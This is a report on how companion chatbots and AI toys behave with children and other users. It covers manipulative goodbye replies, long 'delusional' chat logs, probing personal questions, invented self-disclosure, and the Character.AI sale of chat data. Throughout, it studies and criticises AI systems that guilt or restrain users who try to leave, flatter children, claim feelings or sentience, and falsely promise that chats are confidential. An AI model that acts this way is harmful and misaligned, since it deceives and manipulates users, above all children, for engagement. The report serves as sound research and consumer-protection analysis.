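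The third route is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often protest politely when a friend gets up to go ("Already? Stay a bit longer!"). In online role-play, people write actions between asterisks, and a model trained on it may respond to a goodbye by having its character grab the user's arm. On apps with user-made characters, new users will also meet more clingy characters if those characters hold people's attention and the app displays its most popular characters first.

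### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues, led from Harvard Business School, provide the most direct evidence on engagement-seeking. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 12% and 23% of the conversations in three real-world datasets contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later", and the share rose above half among some of the longest chats. Operators therefore often get a clear signal that someone is about to leave, especially from their keenest users.

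The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with simulated users. GPT-4o wrote four friendly messages to each chatbot, and the researchers followed these with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Income at the time |
|---|---|---|
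| PolyBuzz | 59% | Advertising and premium features |
| Talkie | 57% | Advertising and premium features |
| Replika | 31% | Premium features |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Premium features |
| Chai | 13.5% | Advertising and premium features |
| Flourish | 0% | No advertising or premium features |

The average was 37.4% across the first five apps. The researchers included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), for comparison. Its score shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without trying to keep them talking. The other five apps' rates don't closely match how they make money. Chai carried advertising but had the lowest rate of the five, so business incentives can't be the whole explanation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some replies may reflect the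 character's writer more than the company.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some of the replies counted in the 37.4% are fairly mild, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character would not let the user go. The figures date from 2025, and Character.AI has since closed its chats to under-18s.

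To test whether such replies work, the researchers recruited 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of the same five lines or a blunter neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

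| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Teaser ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

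People sent nearly 16 times as many messages after the teaser as after the neutral farewell. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 14 times.) The ratio is so large because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the teaser added about three and a half messages and 80 seconds to the conversation.

Those extra messages were often attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were going. Many were polite. One person reassured a chatbot that said it feared being left alone, and added "You take care of yourself too". Others were annoyed, and one answered "weirdo".

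The teaser kept people chatting by making them curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, people who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the others did. The teaser worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

The needy and restraining lines made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The teaser had neither effect, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that tracked complaints and cancellations would therefore have good reason to remove the needy and restraining lines, but much less reason to remove the teaser, which kept people chatting longest.

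The live experiments have two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye in response to a pop-up instruction, and people who actually need to leave, for dinner or bedtime, might ignore a teaser more often. The teaser also invited an answer, while the neutral farewell closed the conversation. A comparison with a harmless open question, such as "Are you doing anything nice tonight?", would show how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from the habit of answering when someone speaks.

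All 3,458 people in the three experiments were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a subject for later research. Children might find it harder to leave, because adults teach them that walking off mid-conversation is rude, and a young child may believe that the chatbot will be lonely. Children of the Digital Age compares this with the Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet that got children to look after it with far simpler technology. However, many children's chats end because a parent calls them away, whatever the chatbot says.

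### The long conversations of 19 people who reported harm

The farewell experiments lasted a few minutes, while some of the conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) went on for months. The Stanford-led team analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many joined the study through a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious, and one of the users died by suicide. Only four people gave their ages, from 30 to 55, so the study provides no evidence about minors. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o, a general assistant model.

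The researchers drew up 28 categories and had a language model use them to label every message. They then measured how much longer a conversation lasted after each type of message, allowing for how far through the conversation the message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. Flattery that gave the user or the conversation grand importance was also associated with longer chats.

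These are correlations. A declaration of love may keep someone talking, but a person who is already absorbed in a chat will write more and prompt more declarations from the chatbot. After users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, so each side was at least encouraging the other. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and the automatic labels matched the researchers' own only 78% of the time.

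Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average works out at 82. If every message had the same chance of getting an answer, as in the invented example above, an average of 82 would go with a median of about 57. The chance of continuing was therefore not fixed. Most of these users' conversations were short, and a few were very long. An operator that tracked only the typical conversation would have missed the important, very long ones.

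Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they do not optimise their products for the time users spend on them. That may well be true, but imitation and preference training can both produce affectionate, flattering replies even without that goal.

### Talking toys and the child who wants to stop

Consumer groups have tested how products made for young children respond when a user says goodbye. For PIRG's 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four talking toys and managed to hold conversations with three: Miko 3 (a wheeled robot with a screen), Grok (a plush rocket from Curio) and Kumma (a teddy bear from FoloToy). Adult researchers talked to the toys, with the user's age set to five on Miko and Grok.

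When told "I have to go now", the bear Kumma accepted the goodbye and answered, "That's ok. Remember, I'm here whenever you want to talk." Grok sometimes did the same, saying "Catch you later, space explorer", but on another occasion it replied, "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?"

Miko went furthest to keep the conversation going. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", the robot made a frightened face, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When a researcher said they were leaving, it replied, "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." It also said it would feel "very sad" if the user went away, but it was answering a researcher who had asked how it would feel, and a pretend friend could hardly say it would feel nothing. The frightened face is more troubling because nobody had asked about feelings, and a five-year-old can read it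 without understanding the words.

The report says only that Miko and Grok discouraged leaving "at times", so the toys' rates can't be compared with those of the companion apps. Miko also encouraged further use throughout a session by displaying four things to do next after each exchange. The fourth was sometimes content that required a subscription costing $14.99 a month. The suggestions appeared whether or not the family had paid. A child who keeps tapping a locked Disney story may well ask a parent to buy it, so the business incentive here is clear.

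According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a US Senate hearing in January 2026 and objected to its goodbyes, which included "please don't go!" and "take me with you". In the same month, Common Sense Media (2026) published tests of Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It found that all three had features that create emotional attachment, and rated the risk of AI toys "unacceptable". It advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly because of their "engagement-focused design".

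Manufacturers have mostly responded to complaints about sexual content rather than about how the toys keep children talking. After PIRG found that Kumma would discuss sex at length, its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales for a time. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys the following year, Kumma cut such conversations off. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after similar findings, but its toy failed again. After more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys, Amazon said that it requires products from outside sellers to comply with the law. In the replies that Daily Voice quotes, no company mentions how the toys behave when a child wants to stop. FoloToy's change suggests that manufacturers can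 alter what a toy says within a year under enough pressure, and a better goodbye should be easier to write than a reliable filter for sexual content.

For now, ending a session depends largely on a parent. None of the three toys in the 2025 tests had a working time limit. Miko's website advertised one for paying subscribers, so Murray and colleagues bought a subscription and set the limit to 30 minutes a day. The robot carried on after 30 minutes because the limit applied only to a children's area of the phone app. The app's report for parents showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used Miko for more than an hour.

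## Probing questions about a child's life

A personal question is probing if the chatbot does not need the answer to fulfil the user's request. Such a question can prolong a chat just as well as the offer of a quiz, but the child's answer also gives the company a fact about the child, while agreeing to a quiz reveals very little.

The same question can therefore be probing in one chat and not in another. "Who lives in your house?" is probing when a child is practising the 7 times table, but natural when the child wants help with a family tree. A reader can check a doubtful case by imagining two different answers to the question and comparing the replies the chatbot would give. For example, if a child gets 7 × 8 wrong and the chatbot asks who helps with their homework, the question is probing because the correction would be the same whatever the child answered.

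Chatbots complicate this check because they can work almost any fact into a reply. For example, a boy who mentions his rabbit may get an arithmetic problem about rabbits. The check should therefore compare how well each reply does what the child asked for. The level of detail matters too, since a chatbot may need a child's rough age to choose suitable words but does not need a birthday.

Probing questions are not always harmful, and people often ask each other unnecessary questions. But if the child's request does not justify a chatbot's question, the chatbot needs some other reason to ask it.

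### How teachers, counsellors and strangers ask

A chatbot asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025) describes a chatbot for pupils that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. When a boy typed "How does it work?", it replied "How does what work?" The chatbot needed to know what he meant by "it" to give a useful answer.

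Teachers and parents ask dialogic questions when they read with a child, to get the child talking and thinking. Some are about the story, such as "Why do you think the dinosaurs left the beach?", and others touch on the child's life, such as "Have you ever been to the sea?" The adult may not need the answer, because the question is meant to give the child practice in putting it into words.

A counsellor asks many personal questions, but the client has come to talk about their life. The counsellor must also keep what the client says confidential, except when someone is in danger, and can get help. A chatbot can ask the same questions without these duties.

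Polite small talk can fit the definition of probing and still be harmless. A hairdresser who asks about your weekend does not need to know, so the question counts as probing. It is harmless mainly because "fine, thanks" is a complete answer and the hairdresser will probably soon forget it. A chatbot's "How was your day?" is equally mild if the chatbot accepts "fine" and moves on, but not if it asks three more questions and stores the answers.

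These invented examples apply the definition to three chats.

| The child writes | A question that helps with the request | A probing question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is 7 × 8 54?" | "Do you know what 7 × 7 is?" | "Do your parents get cross when you make mistakes?" |
| "Tell me a bedtime story about a dragon" | "Should the dragon be friendly or scary?" | "What are you afraid of at night?" |
| "School was bad today" | "Do you want to talk about it, or do something else?" | "Which school do you go to?" |

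Personal questions are easier to judge in the homework chat than in the bedtime story, where a chatbot could justify almost any question on the grounds that a story about the child's own fears might be better. Asking "What shall we call the hero?" gets most of the benefit of a personal story, because the child can give her own name or make one up.

The definition works least well for the child who had a bad day, because she has not asked for anything. Any kind adult would ask her, "What happened?" Asking whether somebody hurt her is personal, but it may be necessary for her safety. The name of her school would matter only if someone were going to contact the school, which a chatbot normally can't do.

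### Taking turns at telling secrets

People getting to know each other tend to take turns at self-disclosure, or sharing personal facts, feelings or secrets. One person mentions a dull weekend, the other admits to feeling lonely, and the next exchange can go a little deeper. The psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues turned this pattern into a list of 36 questions that become steadily more personal, and pairs of strangers who worked through it felt closer afterwards.

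In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), a robot asked people nine of Aron's questions, starting with three casual ones and ending with three deeply personal ones about themselves and their relationships. Only the person answered, whereas both partners answer in Aron's procedure. Some versions of the robot also made short listening noises or followed up on what the person had said.

Other designers invent things for the machine to share in its turn. The robot in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) opened every session with "Hey there, how is your day going so far?" For half of the comparison, the researchers gave it a fuller persona, with "fictional" lived experiences or "fictional" summaries of earlier conversations to share with the user.

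People take a risk when they confide in each other, because the listener may laugh or repeat what they said. The risk keeps them from revealing too much too soon, and it makes confiding a sign of trust. A chatbot can write "I was so nervous on my first day at school too" in about a second, but it never had a first day at school and loses nothing if the child tells everyone. The child may still feel that she should share something in return, and what she shares about her life will be true.

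A chatbot can also immediately match how personal a child's messages are, whatever the level. A classmate who hears something very private may go quiet or change the subject, which is a clumsy but useful signal that the conversation has become too personal for the friendship. A model that continues text in the same vein is unlikely to do either.

### Do questions and invented confessions make people say more?

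*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which adults told a chatbot more when it made small talk or asked for information one item at a time. They also told a mental health chatbot more when it disclosed something about itself. In another experiment, people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they believed that a machine handles information more securely.

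Most of the studies with children come from robotics and are now dated, because a robot from 2022 or 2023 could hold far less of a conversation than a current chatbot. *Better Data from AI Users* (2023), the most relevant of them, was a field experiment in family homes. Its robots made two kinds of statement, one that disclosed something about the robot and one that involved the child. Each kind strengthened the other's effect on what children disclosed, though the two affected different aspects of it. As the title suggests, the researchers regarded fuller talk from children as better data.

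*Getting acquainted* (2022) studied first meetings between children and robots. It repeated earlier work which had found that people feel more positive towards a new partner the more self-disclosure they perceive. By 2024 the idea was being used in robot design. In *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion*, researchers gave a robot a background story with hobbies and preferences, and introduced it to families in a video of about two and a half minutes before they met it. They wanted to build rapport, and listed increased self-disclosure among its desirable results.

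These experiments make it likely that a current chatbot's questions and made-up stories about itself would also lead a child to reveal more, but they don't show how much more. There is even less evidence on teenagers. A sixteen-year-old may find a robot's made-up hobbies silly but still answer a personal question from ChatGPT late at night.

### "Being six years old must mean you're very smart"

*Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes StoryMate, a research system built on GPT-4 that reads stories to young children and talks with them about the stories. Its chatbot, Sparky, introduces itself as a reading companion and asks for the child's name, then age. When one child answered six, Sparky replied "Wow, being six years old must mean you're very smart!" and asked about favourite topics, such as space,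 princesses or dinosaurs. It told another six-year-old that they "must know a lot of things already".

The praise is sycophantic, since any child who gives the same age could receive it. It also rewards disclosure, because all the child has done is state an age. Chatbots mostly need users to reveal something before they can flatter them, and here the chatbot asks for the child's age and then uses the answer to flatter the child.

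Chen and colleagues designed the greeting to hold children's attention, after parents told them that it was hard to keep a young child with a story for 15 or 20 minutes. The system uses the child's age to set the difficulty of the language, and works favourite characters into its questions. It repeats the child's name because earlier theory suggested that this strengthens the emotional connection and makes children feel valued. It also affirms each answer before going on, to encourage the child to keep participating. The designers describe these features as "attention-getting mechanisms" meant to help with "relationship-building and emotional bonding".

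The age question is not probing by the definition above, because the answer changes how well the story suits the child. Asking about favourite topics is also reasonable. One father was pleased that a book about the seaside led to questions about princesses, which his daughter loves. The child's name contributes least to the reading, and a nickname would work just as well. The reply "Thanks, I'll choose words that suit a six-year-old" would have explained why the chatbot asked about age and avoided the empty compliment.

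Eleven of the 12 children who tried StoryMate said they liked it and wanted it as a reading companion, and nine used it smoothly. Most of the 14 parents and 13 education experts were positive too, though some found its questions too hard for the children. The researchers did not compare it with a version that skipped the personal questions or the praise. They recruited families through their own social networks, and sessions lasted about 15 to 20 minutes, so the results don't show how months of such greetings would affect children.

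Vahedian Movahed and Martin's chatbot used much less personal information. Pupils typed a name, grade and age range into a form, and the prompt to the model contained only the age range and the chosen topic. The 63 pupils, who were about 7 or between 12 and 14 years old, asked the questions themselves. Thirteen of them asked seven or more questions in sessions of three to ten minutes, and one first-grader asked 21. These children were willing to talk to a chatbot that didn't ask about their lives, but helpers sat with them, so the study is weak evidence about use at home.

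### What happens to a child's answers

When a child tells a chatbot about a family argument, their words can be used in several ways they do not see, whereas a child who tells a friend can roughly guess who else might hear about it.

A chatbot may remember what a child tells it and bring it up in a later chat. A question such as "How did things go with your brother?" sounds attentive, and memory can save a child from explaining the same learning difficulty every week. But memory may also make the chatbot more agreeable, as it did in the Penn State study of adults.

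It may also change what the child sees. StoryMate's princess questions are a harmless form of personalisation, but an operator that sells advertising or upgrades could use the same information to choose what to offer and when.

Developers may train later models on what a child tells a chatbot. Deleting the chat does not remove the child's words from a model already trained on them, because nobody can simply find and remove a sentence in a model. The risk that a model will repeat one child's words is usually small, but the child has no practical way to withdraw them.

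Other people may read what a child tells a chatbot. According to the commentator Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, an OpenAI system looks for signs that a teenager might come to harm, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact a parent. The parent receives a warning but not the conversation. StoryMate's dashboard, by contrast, records the child's interactions for parents to see. This may suit a six-year-old with a picture book, but a fourteen-year-old with questions about her body would be right to want more privacy.

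Finally, somebody may buy it. Most discussions of children's privacy treated this as a remote possibility until Character.AI ran out of money.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI was built for long conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes users talking with characters for weeks or months while the company stored every exchange. In 2025 the company closed open-ended chat to minors, but their old conversations remained on its servers. On 12 October 2026 its owner, Character Technologies, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and sales.

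The chatbots gave users a false idea of their privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports a filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office. A chatbot could tell a user who asked whether chats were private that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without permission. But the company's privacy policy, which it updated on 1 July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court notice describing tests by consumer groups, in which a "therapist" character went further and promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

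A language model produces such a promise because it suits the character. The promise cannot bind the company, and the child has no reason to suspect this.

A group of states first notified the court of their concerns on 14 October. By 18 November they had secured an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of chat data, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe*. By then the company had chosen an opening bidder for its app, models and user accounts. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company chose it, and offered $10 million in cash. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for consent again. Disney separately offered $20 million to license some of the technology,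 and the company said this licence would give Disney no user data.

A bipartisan coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected to the main sale. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included users' profiles and IP addresses, which can reveal a rough location. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the sale included the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

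The states mainly objected that the contract did not limit what the buyer could do with this information. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, stresses that the buyer could have resold the chats and ignored deletion requests. The states pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, they asked the court to reject the terms and, at least, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale. They also asked it to reject the opening bidder.

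On 24 November the company disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs, and the judge approved it as the lead bidder. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to its status. Giella also quotes a lawyer, Madeline Pendley, who thinks no child can meaningfully consent to such a transfer.

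Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much larger bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move with the platform so they could keep using them, and the company denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. Both this sale and Disney's still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

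If the deal goes through on those terms, minors' accounts will get roughly the protection that the states had named as their minimum. Some minors' chats may still be transferred, because some minors will have registered as adults and the company can exclude only the accounts it recognises as a minor's. If, hypothetically, 5% of the other 18.9 million accounts belonged to such minors, about 945,000 of them would move to the buyer. Chats that users wrote at 16 may also be transferred if those users have since turned 18. The states had argued that the law protects chats people created as minors, but the company's statement refers to the accounts of under-18 users.

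The third group is the minors' chats that do not go to the buyer. The company did not say in that announcement whether it will delete them. The buyer also gets the AI models, and if the company trained them on minors' conversations, the buyer gets some information from those conversations too. Jones raised this problem before the auction and wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models.

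Privacy law may settle some of this. A chatbot that had asked children less would have left the court with less to argue about.

### The case for asking

The best evidence in favour of questions comes from reading aloud. Chen and colleagues review research on parents who talk with their children about a story while reading it, and link these conversations to gains in vocabulary, language and critical thinking. Good questions about a story are often personal, because they connect it with something the child knows. Many parents lack the time or confidence to do this every evening, so a chatbot that asks good questions could help, particularly in families where nobody else would ask them.

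The only evidence for StoryMate's questions is that parents and experts liked them. Eleven participants thought its guided conversation could get children to think actively, and one father rated it above many picture-book teachers. The study did not test the children's vocabulary or understanding afterwards. Most of the educational questions in its published examples required no personal information. In one, Sparky asked what a child's hand would feel in a sunny spot and in a shady one. The child had to use her own experience to answer, but the record contains nothing private.

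Questions may also help children reflect on their feelings. A boy who types "I hate football now" may not know why until somebody asks. As a sign of what language models could do, Chen and colleagues point to ChaCha, an earlier chatbot that encouraged children to share their emotions about personal events. A diary or a patient relative can help in much the same way, though a relative is not always available.

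The strongest argument for chatbots asking children personal questions is that the answers can reveal distress early, because some children will tell a chatbot what they would never tell a parent. But asking helps only if the chatbot then responds well and, in serious cases, a person finds out.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites evaluations in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. It also reviews 100 studies on young people and AI. Most of the protections that researchers described in them were only proposals, few had been built, and even fewer had been tested.

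Brinsa describes an October 2026 test of whether ChatGPT alerts parents to a child's worrying questions. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning research group, created four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds in different countries and linked each to a parent's account. From each child's account, the center asked 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing at least five days after testing ended. None of the four parents received a warning about eating disorders, although testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute had received one a month earlier, on a paid account.

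Four accounts are too few to estimate a rate. The simulated teenagers also raised the subjects themselves, so the test does not show whether a chatbot that asks about a child's mood would uncover more distress than one that waits. Finding out would require comparing the two and counting how many children got help. Until then, asking every child about home and friends is hard to defend as a safety measure, because it collects a great deal of personal information from children who are fine.

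A chatbot has a much stronger case for asking personal questions when a child has already shown a sign of trouble. If she writes that she doesn't want to go to school any more, the chatbot has a clear reason to ask "Has someone been hurting you?" and "Is there an adult you could tell today?", and it doesn't need her classmates' names to do so.

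## Emoji, affection and playful voice

A chatbot can simply ask a child "Is there an adult you could tell today?", or it can add a nickname, a heart emoji and a promise to always be there. The question is the same, but the additions may change the child's idea of what is asking it. A company can switch most of these additions on or off separately, though people tend to call them all friendliness. Some contain false statements, and others convey no information.

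Developers are unsure how human a chatbot's persona should be for young users. The issue came up repeatedly when AI companies and product teams named the questions about these users that they found urgent and hard to settle for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*.

### The parts of a playful style

The examples in this table are invented.

| Part | Example | What it implies about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
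| Emoji | "Plants make food from sunlight 🌱☀️" | Nothing |
| Exclamation marks | "Correct!" | Almost nothing |
| Humour | "Why was 6 afraid of 7? Because 7 8 9." | Nothing |
| Slang | "Fractions are lowkey annoying" | That it is about the child's age |
| Nicknames | "Nice one, buddy" | That it is a friend |
| Animated spoken voice | A delighted "Yes!" from a toy | That it is excited |
| First-person feeling | "I'm so proud of you" | That it has an emotion |
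| Promise to be there | "I'll always be here for you" | That it is loyal and will not go away |

Emoji, exclamation marks and jokes mostly change the mood of a reply without stating anything that could be true or false. But "I'm so proud of you" is a statement about the chatbot, and a child could sensibly ask whether it is true.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever feel anything, so it is safer to call the chatbot's claim to be proud doubtful than false. But the sentence isn't evidence of pride, because a model with the right system prompt would write it to any child who finished a worksheet. The promise is easier to judge, because a company can end the chats at any time, as Character.AI did for minors.

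The word "I" is harmless by itself, and "I think you forgot to carry the 1" is a normal way to phrase a correction. Feelings inside a story are also harmless, since a child who asks for a hungry dragon knows that nobody is really hungry. But if the dragon tells the child it is proud of her for talking to her mum, that is a different sort of claim, because her mum is real.

Slang and nicknames fall in between. A shop assistant who says "buddy" isn't claiming to be anyone's friend, but a child may take the word as a sign of friendship when it comes from a chatbot that also remembers her birthday. Speech is harder to sort because a company can delete the emoji from a text reply but can't remove all tone from a talking toy's voice. A delighted tone can suggest a feeling that the words don't mention.

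Even emoji that don't imply that the chatbot has feelings can mislead a child about her own work. For example, a row of stars and fireworks after a wrong answer suggests that she did well.

### Where a heart emoji falls

People send heart emoji to say they love someone, or just that they like something. Putting a chatbot's heart into words often shows which meaning is closer. In "Here's your poem about autumn ❤️🍂", the heart is decorative and means something like "autumn is lovely". In "Sleep well, I'll be thinking of you ❤️", it means "I love you" or something close to it, and reinforces the false claim that the chatbot will be thinking of the child.

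A heart is hard to judge when nothing else in the message is affectionate, as in "Good luck in your spelling test ❤️". An adult would probably read it as a kind way of writing, but a young child, who may more readily see a mind in a machine, could take it as love. Repetition also matters, because a heart from the same named character every night is more like a message from a parent than a heart at the end of one poem is.

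Adults' reactions to texts from other people suggest that decoration and affection are harder to separate in practice. Scimex's *Emojis could make your relationship stronger* (2025) describes an experiment in which adults read text exchanges, focusing on a partner's replies. They rated partners who used emoji as more responsive than those who sent only text, whether the emoji were faces or objects. If the same is true of chatbots, a rocket emoji may make a chatbot seem almost as attentive as a smiley does, even though a rocket doesn't express a feeling.

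A cautious designer could therefore keep the rocket emoji in the space quiz and drop heart emoji aimed at the child, since the poem about autumn would lose very little without them.

### A chatbot that cares and one that says it can't

The most relevant experiment with minors tested statements of care. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they publicly filed their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

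Each participant read two chats between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a school project had been ignored by their group. In one, written in a relational style, the chatbot spoke in the first person, claimed to care and promised support, with lines such as "I hate that happened to you" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, written in a transparent style, the chatbot was supportive but said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talked about what "many students" feel. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group. The chats were 175 and 179 words long, and participants read them in a random order.

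After each chat, the young people rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Some of these measured anthropomorphism (the tendency to attribute human thoughts and feelings to something that isn't human) with word pairs such as "machine-like" and "human-like".

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Significant in the main analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | Yes |
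| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | No |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | Yes |

The young people then said which chatbot they would rather use, and the parents said which they would pick for their child. The relational chatbot was the choice of 66.8% of the young people and 53.4% of the parents. The transparent one was the choice of 13.8% of the young people and 28.8% of the parents, and the rest thought the two equally good.

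These percentages leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Of all 284 young people, about 60% chose the relational style, 12% chose the transparent style, and nearly 10% did not want to chat with either. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five scales, but their ratings of the transparent one did not differ.

Kim and colleagues also found that the young people who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one. They scored 51.3 for anxiety, against 44.9, on a scale where the reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Their family relationships, as rated by their parents, scored lower on the same kind of scale, at 46.6 against 51.9. They were also more stressed, but their depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

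The young people who preferred the relational style had close to average anxiety as a group, although Kim and colleagues describe them as more vulnerable. Only about 35 people preferred the transparent chatbot, and their anxiety was unusually low. Preference accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in anxiety and in family relationships, so a parent could infer little about a child from which chatbot the child liked. The comparison also can't show whether anxiety leads young people to prefer relational chatbots or whether something else explains both.

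### "Similarly helpful"

Kim and colleagues conclude that the young people found both styles similarly helpful, and that a company could therefore use the transparent style without making its chatbot less useful. Their figures don't support this well, because the gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust that they count as a real difference.

The conclusion rests on a p-value of 0.082, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This means the analysis did not clearly detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. The researchers also repeated the analysis seven times, each time adjusting for one further factor, such as how often the young person used ChatGPT. The gaps in helpfulness and trust were significant in the same four of these seven analyses, so it makes little sense to report one as a difference and the other as a tie.

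A rough check using the published averages supports the same conclusion. Even if each person's two helpfulness ratings had been unrelated, the gap would be more than four times its standard error (the amount by which chance typically shifts such a gap). The gap may not have shown up in the main analysis because of how that analysis adjusted for factors such as age. Unless researchers first rescale age, this kind of model can test the gap for an imaginary participant aged zero.

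The young people probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, so a company that switches to the transparent style should expect some complaints. They still gave the transparent chatbot 3.88 out of 5, which suggests they found it useful too.

### Why the relational chatbot may have won

The two chats differed in much more than whether the chatbot claimed to care. The relational chatbot used exclamation marks and words like "totally" and "super", called the student brave and asked "Want to talk about it?" The transparent one cited research and was rather stiff. It said that AI "knows being ignored can be upsetting for students your age", which few people would find comforting. Neither chatbot used emoji, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

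The advice also differed slightly. The transparent chatbot suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the relational one never mentioned the group's side. Some young people may have preferred the relational chatbot just because it agreed with the student more.

The student's lines also differed between the two chats. In the relational chat the student thanked the chatbot, while in the transparent chat the student never did and worried about seeming annoying. Seeing another young person warm to one chatbot gave readers a reason to like it that had nothing to do with its style.

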